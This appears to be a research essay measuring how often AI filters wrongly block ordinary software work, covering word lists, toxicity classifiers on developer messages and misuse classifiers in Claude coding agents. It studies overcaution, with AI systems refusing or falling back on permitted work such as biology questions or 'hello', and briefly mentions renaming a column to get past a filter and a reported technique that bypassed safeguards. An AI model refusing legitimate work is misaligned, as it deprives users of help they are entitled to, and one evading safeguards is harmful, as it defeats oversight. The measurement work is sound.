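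Renaming a column is often practical within one application, but not when the name appears in data that other systems read or write. Code that translates such data still contains the original word. The OHDSI conversion guide *CDM Table name*, for example, tells developers to read a hospital's `gender` column and write 8507 for "Male" or 8532 for "Female" into `gender_concept_id`.

Race takes more code to translate from FHIR to OMOP. HL7's *Populating Race and Ethnicity* explains that OMOP allows only one race and one ethnicity per person, while FHIR records often contain several. A developer has to write rules for choosing one and storing the rest elsewhere, and an assistant whose filter blocks `race` would be little help in writing them.

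### Two collections of schemas and tables

Two public collections make it possible to count how often such names occur. The larger collection of database schemas is *SchemaPile* (2024). Döhmen, Geacu and colleagues built it by searching GitHub in December 2021 for SQL files (scripts for creating and querying databases) that contained the commands `CREATE TABLE` and `FOREIGN KEY`. They downloaded about 700,000 files, removed exact copies to leave 373,153, and extracted tables and columns from those they could parse. They report 221,171 schemas with 1.7 million tables and 10.8 million columns, although their percentages imply about 211,000 schemas. The previous largest collection, *SchemaDB* (2021), had 2,500.

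SchemaPile is still in use. *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) tests language models on a dataset that draws partly on it. But SchemaPile's contents date from 2021, and GitHub has since restricted the kind of search that Döhmen and colleagues used, so they can't update it the same way.

Several biases affect a count of personal fields. Döhmen and colleagues warn that public code may under-represent health and finance, where such fields are probably common. Student exercises could inflate the count. Two of the most common key columns in SchemaPile are `emp_no` and `dept_no`, which also appear in a popular practice database about employees. That database has a `gender` column, and SchemaPile excludes only identical schemas, so a student's slightly altered copy counts again. Test data is another problem. *Column2Vec* (2019), which used 436,545 tables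 from GitHub, had to filter out many dummy tables with columns such as `col1` and `col2`.

Hulsebos, Demiralp and Groth (2021) built GitTables, a collection of data tables rather than schemas, by searching GitHub for CSV files (plain-text tables) with English nouns as search terms. They kept files whose licence allowed redistribution and dropped very small tables. The version they analysed has about 1 million tables and 12.4 million columns.

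This collection leans towards harmless content. Hulsebos and colleagues left out search terms such as "killing", which might return offensive tables, and removed any table with a column name containing "twitter", "tweet", "reddit" or "facebook". A few repositories also contribute many near-identical tables because they store repeated snapshots of the same data.

### Published frequencies

Hulsebos and colleagues assigned a type, such as "gender" or "email", to many of the columns and published the share of each type in a subset of tables.

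| Column type | Share of columns | About one column in |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name | 2.202% | 45 |
| Address | 0.163% | 610 |
| Email | 0.042% | 2,400 |
| Gender | 0.040% | 2,500 |
| Ethnicity | 0.030% | 3,300 |
| Birth date | 0.017% | 5,900 |
| Race | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| Nationality | 0.003% | 33,000 |
| Sex | No figure | – |
| Religion | No figure | – |

Gender columns are about as common as email columns. With 12 columns per table on average, at most one table in about 210 would have a gender column.

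These percentages count columns by their assigned type, while a word filter matches names. Hulsebos and colleagues assigned types in two ways, by matching a column's name exactly and by using a language model to compare meanings. The second method could class a column called `sex` as gender. They don't specify which method produced these percentages, so the 0.040% could be higher or lower than the share of columns with "gender" in their names.

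The type "race" also mixes several meanings. Its most frequent values are "Men", "Human" and "White". "Men" probably comes from sports results and "Human" from fantasy games, so a filter that blocked `race` to avoid a sensitive subject would often block unrelated uses of the word.

There is no comparable figure for database schemas. Döhmen and colleagues list SchemaPile's 15 most common column names, and none of them is a personal characteristic from the table above. Data from SchemaPile-Perm, a freely downloadable tenth of the collection, gives a loose upper limit. According to SchemaPile's website, the fifth most common column name there is `user_id`, with 10,718 uses. The subset has about 1.3 million columns (199,000 tables with an average of 6.7 columns each), so any lower-ranked name, such as `gender` or `sex`, accounts for at most about 0.8% of them. That limit is 20 times the GitTables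 figure for gender, so the true share could be much lower.

### How to count the missing number

The website includes a short program for counting column names in SchemaPile-Perm, and a researcher could adapt it to count listed words:

```
remove dummy tables and near-copies of the same schema
for each schema:
    for each table:
        for each column:
            split the column name into words
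            if any word is on the list:
                record the word, column, table and schema
```

The researcher should report the share of columns, tables and schemas with a match. Health schemas should have their own count, since there are probably too few of them for the overall rate to apply to a hospital.

The word list also needs translations. Döhmen and colleagues found that 16% of the tables whose language they could confidently identify had names in a language other than English, most often Spanish or Portuguese. The word for sex in both languages is `sexo`, which substring matching on `sex` would catch but exact matching would miss.

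Annotators should then check a sample of the matches with the whole table in view. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) show how much this context can help. They labelled 2,061 GitTables columns by hand and tested two widely used tools that flag private data by its type alone. Only 52% and 53% of the columns these tools flagged were sensitive. The figure for Qwen3 14B, a language model, was 57% when it flagged columns by type and 73% when it rechecked them in the context of the full table. It still found 94% of the sensitive columns, down from 97%. These systems look for private data, not offensive words, but the surrounding columns should also help annotators tell whether a column named `race` refers to a patient's race or a horse race.

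### One field in a patient-record application

A column's share of the schema is a poor measure of how much of the code it affects. In an invented example, a clinic application written in Python has 60 database columns and 20 files. One column is `gender`, a word that appears in nine of the files. The table shows those nine files and what would happen if the team renamed the column `pt_code` to get past a filter.

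| File | Purpose | Example | After the rename |
|---|---|---|---|
| `models.py` | Defines a patient in code | `gender = CharField(max_length=7)` | Word gone |
| `0001_initial.py` | Migration: creates the database table | `("gender", CharField(max_length=7))` | Word stays |
| `forms.py` | Lists the fields staff fill in | `fields = ["name", "gender"]` | Word gone |
| `validators.py` | Rejects invalid entries | `if gender not in ALLOWED:` | Word gone |
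| `patient_form.html` | Displays the form | `<label>Gender</label>` | Word stays |
| `fhir_export.py` | Sends records to hospitals | `{"gender": patient.gender}` | Word stays |
| `omop_load.py` | Prepares data for research | `row["gender_concept_id"] = 8532` | Word stays |
| `sample_patients.json` | Supplies FHIR records for tests | `"gender": "female"` | Word stays |
| `openapi.yaml` | Documents the interface for other programs | `gender: {type: string}` | Word stays |

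The rename removes "gender" from only three files. Staff still need a label they can read, and outside systems still require the standard names. The original migration usually stays too, because a new installation runs every migration in order. The rename also needs a second migration, which contains the word because it changes `gender` to `pt_code`. The application now has 21 files, seven of which contain "gender".

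Test data can contain other listed words. HL7 publishes a sample patient whose record includes a source field called `SEX`, the phrase "Sex Assigned At Birth", and a comment that the patient transitioned from male to female in 2001. A developer who copies this record to test an export could trigger a filter that doesn't list "gender".

How much help the developer loses depends on where the filter acts, and complaints from Copilot users point to filtering of both prompts and output. Suppose first that a prompt filter lists "gender", and that the assistant reads the current file and two others in full. If the three files are a random selection, the chance that at least one contains the word is

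1 − (11/20 × 10/19 × 9/18) = 86%

The column is 1.7% of the schema, but it appears in 45% of the files and would cause the filter to block 86% of the prompts. The filter could block a developer's prompts while they edit the appointment calendar, which contains no reference to gender, because `models.py` is open in another tab. After the rename, the filter would still block 73% of prompts.

Developers choose which files to open based on their task, not at random. Someone working on invoices might not open a patient file all day, while someone working on the export would probably have several open at once. Many assistants also send only part of each file, which would lower the rate.

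An output filter would not affect work on the calendar, because the assistant has no reason to write `gender` there. But adding the `gender` field means writing the word in all nine files, and the assistant could stall in each one. If the filter cuts off a suggestion at the blocked word, the developer also loses the rest of it, such as the remaining fields in `openapi.yaml`. An exemption for words already in the project would prevent the stalls in eight of the nine files, since the word is new only in the first.

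## Toxicity classifiers on developers' comments

A word-list filter that includes "gender" blocks the word in a patient record as well as in a joke about women. A classifier filter might tell the two apart because it also uses the surrounding words. Vendors haven't published how well their classifiers do this on source code. The closest evidence comes from researchers who ran toxicity classifiers on developers' messages in code reviews, chat rooms and bug reports.

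### From text to score to decision

A toxicity classifier turns a text into a score between 0 and 1. The simplest kind gives every word a weight *w*, adds the weights to a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into that range:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ*w*))

Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels people gave thousands of example texts. If most of the examples containing "kill" are threats, "kill" gets a high weight. Suppose that weight is 3.5, *b* is −3, and the other words in "kill the process" have weights of zero. The score is then 0.62. Training on developers' messages might give "process" a weight of −2, which would lower the score to 0.18. (These weights are invented.) Newer classifiers represent a word differently depending on its neighbours, but they also learn from examples, and few social-media posts mention killing a process.

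Perspective is a free toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The classifier's score estimates how many readers would see a comment that way, and the operator picks a threshold above which the comment counts as toxic. A GitHub thread about a similar classifier suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 and gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 flags the insult but lets "kill the process" through, while 0.5 flags both.

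An operator can also set two thresholds. In an example from *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, texts scoring below 0.1 pass, texts above 0.5 fail, and a language model judges the rest.

### Five detectors in 2020

*A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2020) tested five detectors on 6,533 code review comments from Android, Chromium OS and LibreOffice. It also used 4,140 chat messages from the Ethereum project and, for comparison, 3,000 general online comments. Two people labelled the developers' messages by hand.

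Besides Perspective, they tested STRUDEL, built by other researchers for software discussions, and Hate Speech Detection, trained on tweets. The other two, DPCNN and BERT with fast.ai, are neural networks trained on Jigsaw's collection of online comments. The table gives each detector's precision and its recall, the share of toxic comments it catches. The last column is calculated from these figures and the number of toxic and legitimate comments.

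| Detector | Precision, general comments | Precision, code review | Recall, code review | Legitimate reviews flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 76% | 40% | 76% | 29% |
| STRUDEL | 73% | 35% | 86% | 41% |
| DPCNN | 90% | 71% | 29% | 2.9% |
| BERT with fast.ai | 89% | 66% | 25% | 3.2% |
| Hate Speech Detection | 89% | 71% | 5% | 0.5% |

Perspective and STRUDEL flagged far too many comments, while the other three missed most of the toxic ones. STRUDEL replaces software terms such as "kill" and "abort" with neutral words, but only when it measures politeness. It also uses Perspective's score for the original text, so "kill" can still make it more likely to flag a comment.

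The rates in the last column are much higher than they would be on ordinary comments, at least for Perspective. Toxic comments are rare, so Sarker and colleagues included every code review comment that Perspective had scored above 0.5. These 3,213 comments made up about half the sample but only 0.24% of the 1.34 million comments in the original pool. Perspective's false-positive rate on the whole pool therefore can't have been much higher than 0.24%, compared with 29% on the sample.

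Sarker and colleagues then retrained the two neural networks on the developers' messages. On code reviews, the recall of BERT with fast.ai rose from 25% to 69% and its precision from 66% to 78%. By the same calculation, the share of legitimate comments it flagged also rose, from 3.2% to about 4.9%. The model flagged more than twice as many comments overall, so its precision could improve even as the number of wrong flags grew. If a vendor reported only precision, this change would look like a reduction in wrongful blocks.

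DPCNN improved more, to 88% precision and 89% recall. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 95%, but the reported accuracy was 92%. In a later test on a larger set of reviews, a retrained DPCNN had 81% precision and 76% recall.

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to repeat the whole benchmark after that. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for research that relies on such tools. Even before the shutdown, Perspective was hard to use as a fixed standard. The benchmark results imply that it flagged about 2,500 code reviews, although it had previously scored 3,213 of the sampled reviews above 0.5. Jigsaw updated the model periodically, which may explain the difference.

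### Violent and rude words with technical senses

Sarker and colleagues listed words that most of the detectors misread. Several describe violence or death in everyday speech.

| Word | Meaning in software | Example from the messages |
|---|---|---|
| kill | End a process, or delete code | "so let's kill them" (unneeded pieces of code) |
| execute | Run a program | A question about programs that the kernel executes |
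| die, dead | Stop running; no longer in use | "Remove the old, dead code." |
| junk, garbage | Meaningless data | "input may have junk data" |
| dump | Write out stored data | Advice to use `json.dump` |
| daemon | A program that runs in the background | A remark about the setting `USE=daemon` |
| dirty | Changed since it was last saved | "dirty bits" |
| naked | A pointer without a wrapper to manage its memory | "naked C++ pointers" |

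Some detectors also misclassify unfamiliar words in capitals, such as `DCHECK`, a check that Chromium's programmers write into their code. The list doesn't include counts, so it is unclear how many of the wrong flags came from these words. Five years later, *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) still named "kill", "dead" and "dump" as a challenge for general detectors.

A detector that ignored the words altogether would make other errors. It would miss "go kill yourself", which also appeared in the chat messages, and the rudeness of a reviewer who calls a colleague's code garbage. To avoid both kinds of error, a detector has to identify what the word refers to.

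### A detector trained on code reviews

Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2022) went on to build a toxicity detector for developers, described in *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR*. They trained it on 19,651 code review comments, 6,533 from the benchmark and 13,118 from OpenStack, a cloud-computing project. About 19% were toxic. Under the labelling rules, all swearing counted as toxic, even when friendly, but developers' comments calling themselves stupid usually did not count.

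ToxiCR first cleans up each comment. It removes web addresses and symbols, expands contractions, and undoes disguises such as "sh*t" and "duumbbbb". Three further steps are optional:

- splitting identifiers, so that `isCrap` becomes "is Crap"
- deleting 90 programming keywords, such as `while` and `catch`
- counting swearwords from a list of 85

Sarker and colleagues tried every combination of these steps with ten learning algorithms. The best version used BERT, a language model that takes each word's context into account, and deleted the keywords. It had a precision of 90.7% and a recall of 87.4%, compared with 45% and 70% for Perspective on the same comments. Deleting keywords made no statistically significant difference to BERT, and the best version didn't split identifiers, so most of its advantage over Perspective probably came from training on developers' own messages.

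ToxiCR, which was trained on code reviews, wrongly flagged 373 of 15,819 legitimate comments, or 2.4%, compared with about 21% for Perspective. Software words caused 40% of ToxiCR's errors, including one on "you probably wanted 'die' here", in which a reviewer was recommending a command. Another 45% were general misinterpretations, often of phrases such as "get rid of" and "messed up", and 13% involved developers criticizing themselves. About 2% involved `WTF`, the name of a section of code in the browser engine WebKit.

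### ToxiCR on 101.5 million comments

For *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker and colleagues ran ToxiCR on 101.5 million comments from GitHub pull requests. It flagged about 756,000, or 0.74%. Two people checked a random 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 of them toxic. The other 68, or 11.3%, were wrong flags. Applied to all the flagged comments, that share gives

756,000 × 68/600 ≈ 86,000 wrong flags

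With the study's margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, the number could be anywhere from 66,000 to 105,000.

The 11.3% is a share of the comments that ToxiCR flagged, so it isn't the false-positive rate. Calculating that rate requires the total number of legitimate comments. Some of the 100.7 million comments that ToxiCR didn't flag were toxic, and nobody labelled a sample to estimate how many.

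We can estimate the missing number from ToxiCR's results on locked GitHub discussions, where it caught 87% of the toxic sentences. If it did equally well on pull requests, the 670,000 toxic comments it found there were 87% of a total of about 770,000. That leaves 100.7 million legitimate comments and a false-positive rate of about 0.085%, or one in 1,200. The estimate hardly depends on the 87%, since the rate would be 0.09% even if ToxiCR had caught only a tenth of the toxic comments.

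This rate is far below the 2.4% measured on the training data. At 2.4%, ToxiCR would have wrongly flagged about 2.4 million comments, three times as many as it flagged in total. The training data had many more borderline comments because Sarker and colleagues used Perspective's scores to choose them. A false-positive rate measured on a test set full of difficult cases can therefore be almost 30 times the rate in everyday use.

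The 0.085% figure may still be somewhat too low. The two checkers knew that ToxiCR had flagged all 600 comments, which could have influenced them. They also followed the rule that all swearing is toxic. If a vendor doesn't mind developers swearing, many more of the 756,000 flags would count as wrong.

### Language models as moderators

A general language model can also detect toxicity if its instructions define the term. In *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, Imran and Sarker (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B in this way, along with ToxiCR, on 8,723 threads about software bugs. They then labelled 203 threads that both detectors had flagged or that one had scored at 0.99 or higher. In this selection, 80 of the 186 threads that ToxiCR had flagged were toxic, as were 59 of the 165 that Llama had flagged, so more than half of each detector's flags were wrong.

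Bug reports are hard to classify because they often include stack traces, the lists of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. Strings such as `.ass` and `nerd-font` in these traces caused false detections. The threads also averaged more than ten comments each, and one wrongly flagged comment was enough to flag the whole thread.

Imran and Sarker also counted profane software names as toxic. Their example is a settings line that turns on `thefuck`, a tool that corrects mistyped commands. The label may be reasonable in a study of professional conduct, but an assistant that refused to write the line would block a working configuration.

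Newer models produce far fewer false positives. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) tested Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labelled. It flagged none of the 696 legitimate conversations, but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones. At 95% confidence, the first result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.4%.

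Rahman and colleagues then ran a smaller model, Ministral 14B, on 124,757 conversations from 340 popular projects. They instructed it to distinguish hostility towards people from harsh criticism of code. Ministral flagged 805 as toxic. A second program picked out the 1,874 conversations where Ministral was most likely to be wrong, and people reviewed those. The reviewers reversed 14 of its toxic labels and found 155 toxic conversations that it had missed. In a random sample of 200 toxic labels they hadn't reviewed, seven were wrong.

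By these figures, Ministral wrongly flagged at most about 40 conversations, or roughly 0.03% of the legitimate ones, and missed about a quarter of the toxic ones. So a small language model with suitable instructions rarely flags ordinary GitHub conversations wrongly, but it still misses many toxic ones. Stronger models than the two tested are available and may miss fewer.

Training on developers' messages doesn't guarantee a similar result. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes ToxiShield, a browser extension whose detector had 98% precision and 96% recall on the team's own set of review comments. Rahman and colleagues trained that detector with the published code and data and ran it on 5,000 of their conversations. Their reported scores imply that it flagged about 14% of the legitimate ones, compared with roughly 0.7%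 in its original test. It often flagged a discussion because of a single frustrated remark, regardless of the rest.

### From conversation to code

All these studies cover what developers say to each other about code. A filter in a coding assistant reads identifiers, code comments and string literals, which rarely address anyone. The surrounding sentence can show what "them" means in "Let's kill them", but the only context for `kill_all` may be a file name. The available datasets are also overwhelmingly English, as *Combating Toxic Language* (Zhuo, Yang and Peng, 2025) points out, while programmers name things in many languages.

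One error in the ToxiShield study suggests how a word in an identifier could trigger a filter. A reviewer suggested renaming something to `is_disgusting_for`, because the existing name implied that an item in the program was disgusted by whoever picked it up. ToxiShield's rewriting model treated this helpful comment as toxic because the suggested name contained the word "disgusting".

A toxicity classifier flagged 1.16% of the files in The Stack, which is the closest thing to a test on code itself, but nobody checked how many of those flags were wrong. Vendors' classifiers also detect different things. Microsoft's, for example, scores violence separately, and a model that detects violence may score "kill" higher than one that detects rudeness.

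A direct test would run a vendor's own classifier, at the threshold set in the product, on prompts and suggestions drawn from ordinary repositories. If its false-positive rate were close to ToxiCR's estimated 0.085%, 100,000 independent suggestions would produce about 85 wrong flags, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 20%. Annotators would need to read only the flagged suggestions, since nearly all the others would be legitimate. To test whether particular words cause the flags, the researcher could submit pairs that differ in one word, such as `kill_worker` and `stop_worker`. By saving the raw scores or severity grades, the researcher could see how the rate changes with the threshold. Outsiders could already try this on the filters in Microsoft's Azure service, although Copilot may use different settings.

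## Misuse classifiers in coding agents

Toxicity classifiers look for abuse aimed at people. Misuse classifiers, which also affect coding agents, look for requests that could help someone launch a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Anthropic has published some figures for the misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released on June 9, 2026.

When one of these classifiers fires, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead of Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the three targets. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic made the biology classifier so broad that Fable 5 fell back to the less capable model on most biology and chemistry questions. Approved organizations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with some of the safeguards removed.

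### What the classifiers check

When a developer types "fix the failing test" into a coding agent, the agent sends that instruction to the model along with its system prompt, descriptions of the tools it can use, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. It then opens the test file, runs the test, and adds the file and the error message to its next request. After a few steps, the developer's words are a tiny part of the text sent to the model.

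Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. A researcher who tests only typed prompts will miss these blocks, and a log that keeps only the user's messages won't contain the text that caused them.

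Tool descriptions can also trigger misuse classifiers. One classifier is meant to detect attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and Anthropic warns that a harmless tool can trigger it by including a `reasoning` field for the model to fill in. Because the agent sends its tool descriptions with each request, one such tool could cause unrelated tasks to be blocked.

The classifiers also check what the model writes, so a refusal can arrive partway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output.

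### The "hello" report

On the day Fable 5 launched, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed issue 66657 in the GitHub repository for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) quotes his complaint that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, on the first turn of "essentially every session" on his account, including one in which he typed only "hello!". The agent had not yet read any files or called any tools.

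*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), by Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, adds that "hello" set off the classifier in six consecutive sessions. Famulare had connected outside tools with names such as `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections` to Claude Code. He concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed text at the start of every request, which includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and names of connected tools. A biology classifier could easily mistake epidemiological names for evidence of biological research.

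This is Famulare's inference, and nobody outside Anthropic can see the classifier's scores to confirm it. It fits Anthropic's description of what the classifiers read, but something else about his account could explain blocks in nearly every session. One test would be to type "hello" in many new sessions, half with the tools connected and half without. If the names are the cause, the fallbacks should occur only when the tools are connected. Connecting the tools one at a time would then show which names cause them.

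If Famulare is right, a user's fallback rate may depend more on which tools are connected than on what they ask. For example, a disease-modelling team could lose access to Fable 5 while fixing a web page.

### Fable 5's rates from June to November

Anthropic has adjusted these classifiers several times since the launch.

| Date (2026) | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, on average |
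| July 1 | New cyber classifier | More harmless coding and debugging requests flagged; no figure |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The July change followed a dispute with the US government. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 the government applied export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. The 5% figure from June may therefore be too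 low for the July version.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August update. Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data built from those rules. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks on questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology.

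The 85% figure covers only biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products, so a programmer whose fallbacks came mainly from the cyber classifier would have noticed much less improvement.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, breaks down the November figure of 55%. In early testing across Anthropic's chat and agent products, cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These average to 55% only if cyber accounted for roughly three quarters of the blocks in the two categories.

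We can combine these figures into a rough estimate for Claude Code if we assume that, of every 100 fallbacks just before the August update, 20 came from the biology classifier and 80 from the cyber classifier.

| | Biology | Cyber | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| After the August update | 3 | 80 | 83 |
| Fable 5.1 | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

By this estimate, a Claude Code user now sees about 85% fewer fallbacks than in July. A different split between biology and cyber would hardly change the result, because the published reductions combine to about 91% for biology and 84% for cyber. The estimate assumes that the same amount of work produces each total and that the August and November percentages, which cover several products, apply to Claude Code. It doesn't give a current session rate, because Anthropic's July announcement included no starting rate.

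The rate also depends on the model. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions, while the newer Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" for both Opus models, so two developers may get different results from the same request.

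### Why fallbacks per session are not a false-positive rate

A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" for Fable 5. Anthropic had actually reported a firing rate, which is the share of sessions with a fallback, including fallbacks that stopped real misuse.

If 4,000 of 100,000 sessions involve a fallback, the firing rate is 4% regardless of how many of those fallbacks are wrongful. If 3,000 of the 4,000 sessions contain requests that the classifier should stop, it wrongly interrupts 1,000 of at most 97,000 legitimate sessions, or about 1%. If only 100 do, it wrongly interrupts 3,900 of at most 99,900, or about 3.9%. Anthropic's figure is still useful as a ceiling, since wrongful fallbacks can't have affected more sessions than all fallbacks did.

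That ceiling applies only to the average session. The same practitioner reported far more blocks in defensive security work, where terms such as "CVE" (an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) often triggered a fallback. Famulare's rate was close to 100%.

Sessions also vary widely in length. The blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that a chat session may contain a single request, while an agent's session may contain hundreds. If 5% of 200-request sessions had one fallback each and the rest had none, the rate would be one fallback per 4,000 requests.

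Some interventions don't appear in a count of fallbacks. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard, hidden from users, that made it less useful for developing competing AI models. Claburn reports Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy the day after launch. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning now produce a block with no fallback.

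Measuring a false-positive rate also requires deciding which blocks are wrong. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories and defines a false positive as a block on a use the classifier isn't meant to stop.

| Category | Example | Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 | False positive if blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block | No |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block | No |
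| Low-risk dual use | Testing encryption protocols for research | Allow much of it, but block "a large fraction" | Unclear |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding | Allow | Yes |

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that this is part of security professionals' regular work, but the classifier can't confirm the permission, so a block on an authorized test is correct by Anthropic's definition. The same block is wrongful if the definition includes any interruption of legitimate software work. A researcher should report the number of wrongful blocks under each definition, as with disputed names such as `slave`.

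Policy changes can also look like improvements in accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The company explains that part of the drop comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, a use the company had previously tried to block in some cases. Some of the blocks that disappeared were therefore correct under the old policy, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at recognizing harmless work.

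Anthropic's billing rules give another clue to its classifiers' accuracy. The company charges for some blocked requests in the biology, AI development and reasoning extraction categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it measured few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked before any output. This suggests cyber blocks, which programmers are most likely to encounter, are more often wrong. But Anthropic says on one page that the charged categories have the lowest false-positive rates, and on another that they have low volumes of false positives. A classifier that seldom blocks anything can produce few false positives even if most of its blocks are wrong.

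Anthropic has published a proper false-positive rate for a different system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding, to help Anthropic find misuse. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 1% of those the classifier labeled harmless. The 1% is based on the classifier's labels, so it leaves out harmless conversations that both systems flagged.

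### An independent test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test with 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. The test used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects. Each question ran in a separate Claude Code process, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Opus 4.8 then received the same questions as a control.

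| Subject | Reason for including it | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---:|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible concern | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | No plausible concern | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | No plausible concern | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Coursework close to a screened field | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Coursework close to a screened field | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Coursework close to a screened field | 8 of 15 |
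| Virology | Likely target of a classifier | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Likely target of a classifier | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | | **43 of 120 (36%)** |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a fault in the test setup probably did not cause the blocks. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about which of taste, hearing and smell depend on chemicals.

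The 36% block rate depends on which subjects were tested. With only the three neutral subjects, it would have been 0%, and with only the three kinds of coursework near biology and chemistry, 71%. Neither figure estimates how often Fable 5 blocks programmers. The samples are also small, so zero blocks on 45 neutral questions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6%. The classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which is a main point in the test's account, but the difference comes from only four unblocked questions. If those four had gone unblocked at random, all four would have come from the same subject about one time in ten.

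High block rates in biology were expected, because Anthropic had chosen to block most biology questions at launch. The August update was meant to allow this kind of educational question, so repeating the test today would probably give much lower rates.

The computer-security questions drew no blocks, which fits Anthropic's policy of treating education and certification as harmless. This result doesn't show how the cyber classifier handles code, stack traces or vulnerability reports. The neutral questions went through Claude Code without a block, so the agent's standard system prompt didn't set off the classifier in this test. That is consistent with Famulare's theory that his own tools made the difference in the "hello" report, although the classifier may have changed between the two tests.

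Each block in the test appeared as an error, with no answer from a substitute model. According to the test's account, one such error can halt the parent session when an agent starts other agents.

### Benchmark scores with and without fallback

Fallback also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers scored the first version of Fable 5. Some let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions and reported a combined score, while others counted each block as a failure.

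The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with fallback, where Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions, and with blocks counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without it, dropping from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the difference, so at least 37.6% of the questions must have been blocked. Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over mixed tasks can hide a classifier that blocks much of the work in one field.

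Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. Fable 5 still came first, with a combined score of 64.9. These fallback rates apply to the benchmarks, which contain far more graduate-level science than most programmers' work.

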